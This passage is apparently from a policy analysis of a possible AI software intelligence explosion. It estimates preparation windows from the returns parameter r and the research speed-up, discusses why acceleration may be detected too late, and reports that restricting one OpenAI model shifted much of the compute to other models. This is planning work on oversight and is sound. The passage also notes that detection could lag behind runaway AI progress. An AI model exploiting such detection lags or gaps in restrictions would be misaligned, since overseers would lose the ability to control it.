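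Without better data, a cautious company has to prepare for a window of about three months. Finding that r is below 0.9 would triple the time it could count on, to about nine months, so this result would be very useful for planning even though it looks less precise. Finding that r is above 1.5 would leave the minimum at about three months but rule out any plan that needs more than about four.

Better estimates of r narrow the range much less if the speed-up remains unknown. Even with r between 1.5 and 2.1, a speed-up anywhere from 2 to 32 makes the longest possible window 21 times the shortest. If we knew the speed-up exactly but r could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1, the ratio would be only about six. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress was the most valuable thing to measure for working out whether an explosion would occur, but for estimating the length of the window, measuring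 the speed-up should come first.

### Whether the signs would come early enough

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, says that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Suppose a company has fully automated its research and its speed-up is 8. If r is 1.5, five doublings would take seven weeks, and the pace of progress would then be 41% higher. If r is 0.8, they would take nine weeks, and the pace would be 23% lower. The million-fold gain would still be about 11 weeks away in the first case and almost 11 months away in the second, so a company that could measure these changes in pace would have some time left to act.

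Published estimates of software progress range from threefold to more than tenfold a year, which is far too imprecise to show whether progress is speeding up. A company's own measurements could work better, even if they were badly off in absolute terms. For example, a method that always gave twice the true pace would still show whether the pace was rising.

The harder problem is working out why the pace has changed. METR warns that research could accelerate substantially before full automation, as AI takes over more tasks, and that this could happen whether r is above or below one. More chips could also speed up research. To isolate r, a company would have to account for both the partial automation and the added chips.

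Progress might also speed up only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues describe software with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then stop accelerating once AI had finished improving its part. AI is likely to make its first large gains where it can check its own work with little effort, such as in making existing models run faster, so early company data could easily lead to too high an estimate of r.

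A fall in r from above one to below it would be especially hard to detect, because the pace of progress barely changes when r is close to one. For the same reason, detecting it late would add little error to an estimate of the time to a million-fold gain.

Reports would have to arrive quickly to be useful. Anthropic published its August figures in mid-September. With r at 1.5 and a speed-up of 8, the last month of the window would contain almost eight doublings, so the current software could be more than 200 times as good as the version described in a month-old report. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing responses in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

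When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power that Astra used in the analysed training work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, whose increased use made up for about 85% of the drop. Limiting only the most advanced system might therefore leave much of the company's research running, including work that could improve the next system.
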